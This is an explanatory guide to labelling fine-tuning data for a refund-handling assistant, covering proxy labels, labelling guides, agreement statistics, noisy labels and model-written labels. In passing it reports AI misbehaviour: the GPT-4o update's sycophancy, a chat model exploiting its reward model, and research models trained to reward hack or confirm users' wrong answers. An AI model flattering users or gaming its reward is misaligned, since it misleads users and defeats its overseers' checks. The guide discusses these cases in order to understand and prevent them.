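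The discarded decisions are unlikely to be a random sample. When staff take over a doubtful case they often ask for a photograph, so a correct escalation tends to produce a second message. Customers also argue with correct refusals. The filter therefore removes many of the examples from which the assistant would have learned when to escalate and how to refuse. The errors it keeps are all refusals of valid claims. If 240 of the closed tickets were refusals, the 90 wrong ones make up 38% of the refusals in the training set. SFT reproduces the proportions in its labels, so the model will tend to refuse valid claims that resemble those 90.

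Closure is a less accurate test of whether a decision was right than simply assuming that the clerks were always right. It correctly classifies 710 decisions, counting the 530 right ones that closed and the 180 wrong ones that reopened. The assumption would correctly classify 730.

Closure is also a poor way to judge the finished assistant. Suppose the assistant makes the same decisions as the clerks, but its wording is so discouraging that half of the 180 customers who reopened after a wrong decision no longer do so. The closure rate rises from 62% to 71% even though no decision has improved.

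Some companies try to improve the proxy by counting customers who contact them again. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom user asked for such a measure, arguing that silence doesn't reliably show that the problem is solved. The retailer could search for later emails, calls and card disputes from the same customers. This would find people who tried again, but not those who gave up.

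Someone has to read the refusals to find the others. At three minutes a ticket, senior staff could check the 240 closed refusals and the 380 reopened tickets in 31 hours. They would find the 90 hidden errors and recover the 200 discarded decisions. The retailer would then have 730 correct examples, and staff could write the right decision for the other 270. They should also check a sample of the closed approvals. This batch contains no wrong approvals, but customers rarely complain about a refund that the policy did not allow, so such errors would usually go unnoticed without a check.

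### Health cost as a proxy for health need

The same kind of mistake affected a widely used medical algorithm in the United States. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile.

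The scores predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, which made them look healthier than they were. The researchers point to barriers to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between patients with equal scores, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

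The researchers then trained three new predictors, changing only the label. In the top 3% of scores, 14% of patients were Black when the label was total cost, 21% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions label did worse only when judged by spending. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the top group under the total-cost label.

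The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, with Black patients having more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The manufacturer and the researchers tested a label that combined health and cost, which reduced this difference by 84%.

The study is only indirect evidence about generative models, because its algorithm predicts a number rather than text. But the choice of label matters for SFT too, since it also trains a model to match whatever label it is given. A similar pattern is likely among the retailer's 90 abandoned claims. People who find it hard to write in English, or have no time to argue, may be more likely to give up. If so, training on the label "closed" would teach the assistant to refuse those people in particular.

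Ordinary accuracy checks would miss this because they compare the model with the same faulty label. The *Playbook* recommends plotting a measure of the real target against the model's score, separately for each group. It also advises using several such measures, because each has flaws. Diagnoses of chronic illness, for example, miss patients who have not seen a doctor.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

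Labelling by user ratings can go wrong, even though a rating seems closer to the outcome than silence because the user has at least expressed a view. OpenAI found this out with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

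After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, using a score that combines several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

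For example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, so training favours flattery even though the scores from each signal are unchanged.

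OpenAI's account is its own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched because users had responded well. In an earlier statement on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

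*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar warning from the development of 15 versions of a social chat model. The developers trained the model to increase engagement, partly through a reward model, which scores responses by predicting what people will prefer. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On the developers' internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%. In live use, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a sign that training has exploited the reward model's errors. This protects engagement, which is itself a proxy for anything users gain from the conversations.

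Avoiding RL would not prevent sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three benchmarks. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after training on human preferences, and that later stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. SFT lowered the rate at which models abandoned a correct answer under pressure, but raised the rates at which they echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image. The models were small, and the study did not test the ratings that OpenAI used. Still, the results give the retailer a reason to check its demonstrations for flattery, especially if it selects them by customer rating.

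### Choosing the kind of label

The retailer can express its rule through demonstrations, categories, comparisons or logged outcomes. The times below are assumptions for the refund case and include checking the order record.

| Kind of label | What it can express | Staff time for 1,000 tickets | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The decision, reason, tone and next step | 200 hours, at 12 minutes each | The model copies the writer's habits, including padding and flattery |
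| Category | One choice from a fixed list | 50 hours, at 3 minutes each | Awkward cases go into the nearest category, and a right answer can rest on a wrong reason |
| Comparison | Which of two responses is better, even where nobody can define why | 67 hours, at 4 minutes each | Labellers favour length, polish or agreement, and both responses may be wrong |
| Logged outcome | What the customer did next | Almost none | The customer's action has causes other than the quality of the decision |

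Spending 200 hours on demonstrations would be wasteful if most tickets are alike. Categories suit the refund decision because the policy allows only three outcomes and a second person can check the choice. But the label "refuse" doesn't show whether the clerk relied on the delivery date or on a hunch about the customer. Adding the reason for each decision takes a few more seconds and fixes much of this problem.

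Comparisons are better for tone, which the policy hardly covers. But a labeller may prefer the warmer of two replies without noticing that it grants a refund the policy forbids. *CharacterFlywheel* looks for such side effects by counting features like length, emoji and stock phrases in preferred and rejected responses. If a feature is much more common in the preferred responses, the model may learn it instead of quality. The retailer can reduce the risk by comparing only replies that contain the right decision.

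Logged outcomes are most useful for choosing which tickets to read. A reopened ticket, a low rating or a card dispute is a reason to review the ticket again, but none of them proves an error.

A company can also collect several kinds of label during normal work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that shows a human agent two suggested replies. The agent marks the better one, records whether they used it, criticises it, and notes whether the system retrieved relevant information and what was missing. This saves time because the agent has to read the conversation anyway. However, a busy agent may use a reply that is merely passable, so a record of use doesn't show that the reply was good. In this system, a human expert and a language model later check the labels against the conversation.

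For 1,000 tickets, the retailer might categorise them all, write demonstrations for 100 that cover the main situations, and compare pairs of replies only where tone is a problem. The first two tasks would take 70 hours.

### Writing the labelling guide

A labelling guide can have people give their own view or apply someone else's. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive, and argues that a project should choose one deliberately. Descriptive labelling works like a survey, so disagreement between labellers is part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies one written standard, so disagreement means that somebody misread the guide or that the guide is inadequate. Many projects choose neither approach, and end up with labels that don't work as a survey or follow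 a single standard.

Descriptive and prescriptive labelling both have drawbacks. A descriptive project needs labellers who represent the relevant population, perhaps dozens or hundreds for each item, and sincere differences of opinion are hard to distinguish from mistakes. A prescriptive project needs a guide that covers the cases, and whoever writes it may ignore minority views. But because the standard is written down, people can inspect and challenge it.

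The retailer needs prescriptive labels for refund decisions, because a customer's refund should not depend on which clerk labelled similar tickets. To learn whether customers find a reply rude, however, it should ask a range of customers and keep the spread of their answers. It can then write the result into the guide as a rule about wording.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much detail a labelling guide needs by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision with only a short definition. Average agreement was 74% in the first group, 94% with detailed guidelines and 73% with the short definition. On a scale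 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

Giving labellers a short definition therefore had no measurable effect. They seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the people who had been asked for an opinion. A retailer that tells its labellers to "apply the returns policy fairly" should expect the same result. High agreement, however, shows only that people applied the standard consistently, not that the standard was good, since a computer could apply the "closed" rule to the 1,000 tickets with no disagreement.

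A useful entry in the retailer's guide would state the rule, the reason for it, and an example on each side of the line:

- **Rule 4, damage of unknown origin.** If the item is visibly damaged and no photograph or courier report shows when it happened, choose "escalate".
- **Reason.** Staff can ask for evidence, and a wrong refusal costs more than a short delay.
- **Applies.** "The screen was cracked when I opened the box", with no photograph.
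- **Does not apply.** "I dropped it on Sunday." The customer has explained the damage, so choose "refuse".

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking labellers only for facts and letting software apply the rule produces different decisions from asking them whether an item breaks the rule. They invented simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, each prohibiting three features. One group of labellers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people in each group labelled each one.

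In all four settings, people were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically agree. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the fact-finding group what the labels were about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. The difference may arise because people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

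Image and text classifiers trained on the factual labels reproduced the harsher standard and flagged too many violations. Measured against the direct judgements, their accuracy fell as much as it would from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which method is correct. Their labellers were online workers applying fictional rules with nothing at stake, so the gap may be smaller among trained refund staff.

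The finding complicates the result from the Twitter experiment. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that all of Röttger's labellers, including those with the detailed guidelines, judged whether a post had a certain property, not whether a platform should penalise its author. Labellers can thus agree closely on the facts and still produce labels that are too harsh for the decision a company will base on them.

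The retailer should let software calculate the number of days since delivery, because counting days leaves no room for leniency. For matters of judgement, such as whether a scratch counts as use, the guide should show labellers the rule, ask for their decision, and then ask for the facts behind it. If the labels instead come from a checklist of facts ("Is the item marked?"), the assistant will probably refuse more customers than the retailer's own staff would.

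### Trying the guide on hard cases and revising it

A guide that works on ordinary tickets may still have gaps, because most ordinary tickets are easy. The retailer should collect 30 or so awkward ones before it pays for labels in bulk. For example, a kettle fails on day 88, but the customer writes on day 92. Someone returns a gift and has no order number. A customer calls a lamp "faulty" because it is too dim. One message asks about two items, only one of which qualifies for a refund.

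Several people then label these cases separately and compare their answers. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes this as the usual pilot phase of a labelling project, when organisers measure agreement and revise the guide to remove ambiguities. Labellers who join later first work through a small set of documents with known answers. If they do badly, the organisers can retrain them, but improving the guide is better because it helps everyone who joins afterwards. The same cycle applies when a language model does the labelling.

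The right fix for a disagreement depends on its cause. If one clerk overlooked a rule, the guide may need a better layout or the clerk more practice. If two clerks read "within 90 days" differently, the guide must specify whether the fault or the message has to fall within that period. If the ticket lacks a fact that the decision depends on, rewording the guide won't help, and the right label is probably "escalate". If the clerks disagree about what the company owes the customer, whoever is responsible for the policy should decide, because a compromise among the clerks would become company policy without anyone having approved it.

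The retailer should also check the cases where everybody agreed. If the guide gives a clear answer that senior staff find absurd, such as refusing a customer whose kettle caught fire on day 91, the fault is in the rule or the outcome statement behind it. Training labellers more would only make them repeat the mistake more consistently.

Practitioners in other fields work in a similar way. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study about labelling data for self-driving vehicles, reports recommendations to consult domain experts on unclear cases, keep a record of rare ones, and test guidelines with the labellers who will use them. Even with detailed guidelines, labellers always have to use their own judgement for some items, as Röttger and colleagues note. They mention that in 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators.

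Revising the guide can make old labels wrong. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that labellers in most projects don't record which guideline they relied on, so the link between each label and its rule is lost. It proposes storing the guideline with the label. Suppose the retailer extends its fault period from 90 days to 120. If each label includes a rule number and a version of the guide, staff can find every refusal that cited the old limit and relabel those for requests made between day 91 and day 120. Otherwise they must reread every refusal or train the assistant on two policies at once. A developer can also train a model on the written rules themselves.

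## Collecting labels and measuring their quality

Once the guide is written, the retailer can have clerks label the 1,000 tickets, which takes 50 hours at 3 minutes each. Another 18 hours of checks will show how far it can trust the labels. A second clerk labels 200 of the tickets without seeing the first clerk's labels. Senior staff work out the right answers for 100 tickets drawn from every type, and the clerks relabel 60 of their old tickets several weeks later. Each label should carry the clerk's name, the rule number and the guide version, because the checks below depend on knowing who made each mistake and on which ticket.

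### Slips, shared mistakes and open questions

Some wrong labels are random errors, such as when a clerk misreads a date or clicks the wrong button but would probably choose correctly on another day. These errors occur on every type of ticket, and the repeated tickets reveal them because the clerk's new label differs from the old one. Extra labels are a good remedy. If three clerks each make independent mistakes on 10% of tickets, the majority label is wrong on only 2.8%.

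Systematic errors follow a pattern. Suppose several clerks remember the 30-day limit for unwanted goods and wrongly apply it to faulty ones too. They will agree with each other and with their own earlier labels, so checking a clerk's labels against a second clerk's or repeating tickets won't reveal the mistake, and a majority of three will be as wrong as one. The retailer can find the mistake by comparing the clerks' labels with the senior staff's answers, especially if it sorts the mismatches by clerk and ticket type. It then has to correct the clerks and relabel every ticket of that type.

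Clerks can honestly disagree about a label when the guide doesn't cover the case. Suppose a customer returns a lamp after 60 days because it is too dim. One clerk calls this a fault and approves the refund, while another calls it a change of mind and declines. Each makes the same choice again weeks later and can defend it. Neither label counts as noise, because neither breaks a rule in the guide. The remedy is a new rule from whoever is responsible for the policy, not a majority vote among the clerks on shift.

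### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clerks each label the same 200 tickets "approve" or "decline". They agree on 170 (85%), and each approves 80% of the tickets.

| | Second clerk approves | Second clerk declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clerk approves | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| First clerk declines | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Agreement of 85% sounds good, but two clerks who approved 80% of tickets at random would often agree too. Both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the tickets and both would decline 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

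κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32 ≈ 0.53

The clerks achieved just over half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Raw agreement overstates their consistency because most tickets are approvals, which are easy to agree on. A clerk who approved everything unread would agree with either of them 80% of the time, but with a kappa of zero. The second clerk declined only 25 of the 40 tickets that the first declined, and declines are the decisions that cost customers money.

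Röttger's experiment on hateful posts measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 if both responses were equally likely to be preferred.

With 200 tickets, the margin of error on the kappa of 0.53 is about 0.15 either way. Kappa also depends on the mix of tickets. If each clerk had approved half of them, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so the retailer shouldn't compare a kappa from ordinary tickets with one from a batch of hard cases. If both clerks make the same mistake, kappa counts it as agreement.

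If the disagreements are all independent slips, the agreement rate can also be used to estimate the error rate. Two clerks who are each wrong at a rate e will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of decisions between two labels. If they disagree on 15% of decisions, e is about 8%. The true rate would be higher if the clerks make some of the same mistakes, and lower if some disagreements come from gaps in the guide.

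### What wrong labels do to the model

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the labels, as with the clerks' mixed decisions on cracked screens. So if random mistakes flip a share r of the labels between two answers, the best-fitting model gives the wrong answer a probability of r.

The harm this does depends on how the software picks the output. If it always takes the most likely answer, the model is right every time as long as r is below 0.5. If it samples, drawing at random according to the probabilities, the model errs at rate r. Chat assistants often sample to vary their wording, but the word that grants or refuses a refund is sampled too. Once the model has written a refusal, it continues with the kind of reason that followed refusals in training, so the customer gets a fluent and plausible mistake. Lowering the "temperature" setting exaggerates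 the differences between scores, which reduces these errors considerably. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a wrong answer with odds of 1 to 9 drops to 1 to 81.

With three possible answers, if errors divide equally between the two wrong ones, the right answer remains the most likely label until two-thirds of the labels are wrong, compared with half when there are only two answers.

Real errors are rarely spread this evenly. The table shows how 100 wrong labels among 1,000 would affect the model's answers on the same mix of 1,000 new tickets. It assumes two possible answers and a model that fits each type of ticket separately.

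| Where the 100 wrong labels fall | Wrong decisions if the software takes the likeliest answer | Wrong decisions if it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 tickets | 0 | 100 |
| Within a type that has 250 tickets | 0 | 100 |
| Within a type that has 150 tickets | 150 | 100 |
| Filling a type that has 100 tickets | 100 | 100 |

The labels are 90% correct in every row. When the errors make up all of one ticket type, such as cracked screens, every customer with a cracked screen gets the wrong decision, however the software picks its answer. When they make up two-thirds of a type, picking the most likely answer produces more errors than the labels contain, because the model also gets wrong the 50 tickets that the clerks labelled correctly.

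A single error rate for the whole set can't distinguish these cases, so the retailer has to count errors by ticket type. For the same reason, the senior staff's 100 tickets should include every type. A random sample of 50 has about a 35% chance of missing a type that has only 20 tickets.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Training conditions are usually less favorable than the ideal case. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) fine-tuned three small, dated language models on data with deliberate errors. In one task, the models were trained on 10,000 restaurant and business reviews to classify a review as positive or negative. The researchers flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, then tested the models on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews, always taking the most likely output. The table compares the results for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with the derivation's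 predictions, which are based on the model's 94.4% accuracy after training on clean labels.

| Labels flipped | Predicted, likeliest answer | Predicted, sampling | Measured, likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 76.6% | 90.7% |
| 30% | 94.4% | 67.8% | 81.6% |
| 40% | 94.4% | 58.9% | 57.7% |

At 40%, Qwen2 did about as badly as a perfectly fitted model that sampled, even though the test removed the randomness of sampling.

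One likely reason is that every review is different, so the model can't average over many labels for the same input. As an illustration, if a prediction depended on only the five most similar reviews, most of their labels would be wrong 6% of the time at a flip rate of 20%, 16% at 30% and 32% at 40%. This would explain why the damage accelerates as the majority of correct labels shrinks. Qwen2 also went through the training set three times, so it could have memorised individual wrong labels, as Ren's small network did with its conflicting ones.

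The choice of labels to flip may also matter. In a separate comparison with 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 82.3% when the researchers chose the labels at random and 75.5% when they chose those with the most influence on the model. The main results use the 75.5% figure. If the researchers also chose Qwen2's flips by influence, its scores overstate the harm that random labelling mistakes would do.

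Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference. With misspellings in about a tenth of the words in 20–40% of the training reviews, Qwen2 scored between 94.0% and 94.2%. Unlike a flipped label, a misspelling doesn't push the model towards the wrong answer, so correcting customers' spelling isn't a good use of the retailer's clerks' time.

Several results don't fit the trend. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 94.1% on reviews after clean training and 95.1% with 30% of labels flipped, a difference small enough to be chance. On questions about a passage, its score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% but rose to 73.9 at 40%. Repeating the 40% review experiment with three other random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, gave 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Guessing between positive and negative would score about 50%, so the last model had either learned the labels backwards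 or stopped writing valid ones. Most of the study's figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

Qwen2's translation score fell only from 44.8 to 42.7 when the researchers replaced 40% of the French translations with unrelated sentences. This makes sense, because the wrong sentences were all different, so none could become very probable. But the wrong answers to the questions about passages were also varied, and there Qwen2's score fell from 68.0 to 49.7.

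An experiment by Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, comes much closer to the ideal case. They simulated three labellers of differing accuracy, each labelling a share of a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, and trained a model with 780 million parameters on the results. The model scored 77.8% with correct labels, 75.1% with about 37% of labels wrong, 52.0% with 50% wrong, and 26.3% with about 63% wrong. It switched from learning mostly right answers to learning mostly wrong ones at around 50% wrong labels, as the derivation predicts. Training stopped before the end of one pass through the examples, so the model had little chance to memorise them. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that memorisation explains the gap between their results.

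Label flips scattered evenly across the examples are probably less harmful than errors that depend on the input. The April study cites 2022 work by Dawei Zhu and colleagues, who found that BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic, input-dependent noise.

### Finding the bad labels

Rereading all 1,000 tickets would take another 50 hours, so the retailer needs a way to choose which ones to reread. Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a model's predictions for this. The first step is to get a probability for every category on every example from a model that did not train on that example. For instance, the retailer could split the tickets into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

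The method then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability the model gives that category on the tickets that carry its label. Suppose the average is 0.90 for "approve" and 0.55 for "escalate", which is harder for the model to recognise. A ticket labelled "approve" gets probabilities of 0.30 for "approve", 0.60 for "escalate" and 0.10 for "decline". Since 0.60 is above the threshold for "escalate", the method flags the ticket as a probable escalation. Another ticket, labelled "escalate", gets 0.80 for "approve". This is below the threshold for "approve", so the method does not flag the label. Without separate thresholds, it would flag far too many labels in the categories where the model's predictions are least confident.

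Two years later, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the method on ten well-known test sets that researchers had treated as correct. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a sample if there were too many to check. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors, which implied that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the workers checked 5,440 images and confirmed 2,916 errors. A random batch of that size would have contained about 320 errors at ImageNet's estimated error rate.

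Some of these labels are not clearly wrong. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it, even if the workers couldn't agree on another. In film reviews, the workers failed to agree on another label for 552 of the 725 supposed errors. Many of those reviews are probably neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, and a rule for labelling mixed reviews would help more than correcting individual labels. In ImageNet, by contrast, a majority of workers chose the method's suggested label for about half of the errors, and there was no majority for a fifth.

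Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced the wrong test labels more often than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking, but on ImageNet a 6% rise in the share of mislabelled images would have put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. A retailer that can clean only some of its labels should therefore start with the tickets it will use to test the assistant.

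Confident learning can miss consistent labelling mistakes on one kind of ticket, which are the mistakes that matter most to the retailer. It assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category, not on the particular input. Suppose clerks have labelled all 100 cracked-screen tickets "decline". When the method holds out 20 of them, the model has already learned from the other 80, which contain the same mistake. The model confidently predicts "decline", so the method flags nothing. Even without such a pattern, the flags may not match human judgement. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, on a standard set of small photographs, the errors the method found differed from those people recognised. The flags are best used to decide which tickets to reread, along with any examples that the model still hasn't learned late in training, and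 the retailer has to rely on the senior staff's answers to catch the mistakes that these checks miss.

### Weighting labellers by reliability

If some clerks are much more accurate than others, the retailer can give their labels more weight. *REALM* is a method for learning those weights during fine-tuning, without any known answers. It gives each labeller a reliability β between 0 and 1 and treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among the K categories:

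P(label) = β · P(label according to the model) + (1 − β) / K

Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together. A labeller whose choices the model can predict gets a higher β, and labels from someone with a low β have little effect. For example, suppose a clerk chooses one of three categories and the model gives that choice a probability of 0.05. Under this formula, the push towards the label is its usual strength multiplied by the share of P(label) that comes from the model's term. If the clerk's β is 0.9, that share is 0.045 out of 0.078, or 57%. If β is 0.1, it is 0.005 out of 0.305, or less than 2%.

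Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four collections of real labels. In one, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and individual workers' agreement with the reference answers ranged from 9% to 100%. With one label per comment, ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7% accuracy and *REALM* reached 92.4%. With all the labels, *REALM* reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for a majority vote and 91.6% for an older statistical method that estimates each worker's pattern of mistakes. Training on correct labels reached 96.3%.

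Majority voting can even make results worse. On a related task about toxic comments, training on majority-vote labels scored 66.6%, while training on every raw label scored 70.8%. The vote discards the minority's labels, and careful workers are sometimes in the minority.

These gains are probably larger than most companies would see, because the researchers built each training pool from the most and least accurate workers. In the fourth collection, where trained raters were all about equally good, the method made no real difference. It also helped less when unreliable labellers made predictable mistakes. In a simulation with one reliable labeller and two unreliable ones, *REALM* raised the largest model's average accuracy by 17 points when the mistakes were random, but by only 5 when each labeller's mistakes followed a fixed pattern.

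The retailer could use the method for its three categories, but not for full replies, because the formula needs a fixed list of possible labels. The method estimates reliability poorly when there are only two categories. In the physics questions, it gave a labeller who was right 90% of the time a score of just 0.28. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. A more basic problem is that each person gets a single score. A clerk who handles kettles perfectly and gets every cracked screen wrong will look fairly reliable, and the one clerk who knows the rule for cracked screens may look worse than the colleagues who don't. Comparing each clerk's answers with the senior staff's, by ticket type, is cruder but doesn't mark a clerk down for disagreeing with the majority.

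### Labels written by models

A company that pays for human judgement may still receive labels written by a model. Cox (2026) reported this about OpenAI in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published on 22 September by the technology news site 404 Media and based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors doing work for OpenAI. All three said that reviewers must not use AI, and two said that people had lost the work for doing so. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The contractors spoke anonymously and the report does not estimate how many labels were affected, so it shows that the practice exists but not how much it has changed any model.

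Raters who use a chatbot to produce their labels are difficult to catch. One document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. Warning signs include repetitive wording and very fast completion. Chatbot use may also make label quality appear to improve, because two raters who put the same conversation into the same chatbot will probably agree closely, which raises their kappa even though neither rater judged the conversation.

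A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst. Ordinary checks of agreement with careful colleagues can catch both habits, because random choices give a kappa near zero and deliberately bad ones give a negative kappa.

Many companies openly use models as labellers because they are cheap and fast, but a model trained on their labels inherits their mistakes. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large models label the names of people, places and other things in four collections of text, then trained small models on those labels. On one collection, the large model scored 66.2 out of 100 and the small model trained on its labels scored 65.5. With clean labels, the small model reached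 82.0. On all four collections, the small model scored within about 3 points of the large model that had labelled its training data.

The kinds of mistake depended on the prompt as well as the collection. On one set of news articles, the same large model mostly marked names that weren't there when given a basic prompt, but mostly gave names the wrong type when given another. The researchers trained the small models to ignore suspicious labels of one kind at a time, which raised the average score on each collection by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The best version usually targeted the most common mistake. Identifying that mistake takes a small set of clean labels, so labelling with a model still requires the senior staff's 100 tickets.

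A model can also write labels for its own training. The developer might sample several answers and keep the one in which the model is most confident, or have the model revise its first draft and train on the revision. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. They began with 108 models they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Self-training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task, and two of the methods reduced it in 80% of runs. But all seven usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

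Their explanation is that a model's agreement with itself strengthens what it does consistently and weakens what it does only occasionally. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and a model that does this reliably will do it in every draft. These models were given their faults deliberately, so the percentages are weak evidence about an ordinary assistant. The mechanism is still a reason for the retailer not to let the refund assistant label its own training tickets. If the assistant already declines every refund request for a cracked screen, it will label all of those tickets the same wrong way.

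A different model can still be useful as an extra labeller. The retailer could first compare its labels with the 100 labels from senior staff, by ticket type, and then run it on the 800 tickets that only one clerk has seen. If its labels differ from the clerk's on 15% of those tickets, senior staff will have 120 tickets to read, which takes 6 hours.

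## Choosing the examples and running the training

The retailer now has 1,000 past tickets with checked decisions. It keeps 200 of them out of training, a fifth of each ticket type. The 100 that senior staff answered are for the final test, and the other 100 are for comparing versions of the model before then. The retailer then has to decide how many examples to train on, which cases they should cover, who writes the replies, what else to mix in, and when to stop training.

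### How many examples

OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples, and advises developers who see no effect from 50 to rethink the task or the prompt before adding more. This is sensible because 50 consistent examples should change the model's behaviour at least a little. If they don't, the model may already behave that way, or the input may lack something the decision depends on, such as the delivery date. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* suggests starting with more, at least 100 to 500. LIMA used 1,000, but it was training a general assistant that had to handle many kinds of requests.

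None of these figures comes from refund tickets, so the retailer should get its own by training on 75 examples, then 150, 300 and 600, keeping the same mix of cases. A small gain may be due to chance. Suppose the model gets 85 of the 100 comparison tickets right after training on 300 examples and 88 after 600, because the second version corrected five errors and made two new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur almost half the time.

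The retailer learns more from looking at which tickets the model still gets wrong. If most of the errors are in ticket types with few examples, the set is too small for those types, and adding another 300 everyday returns won't help.

### Which cases to cover

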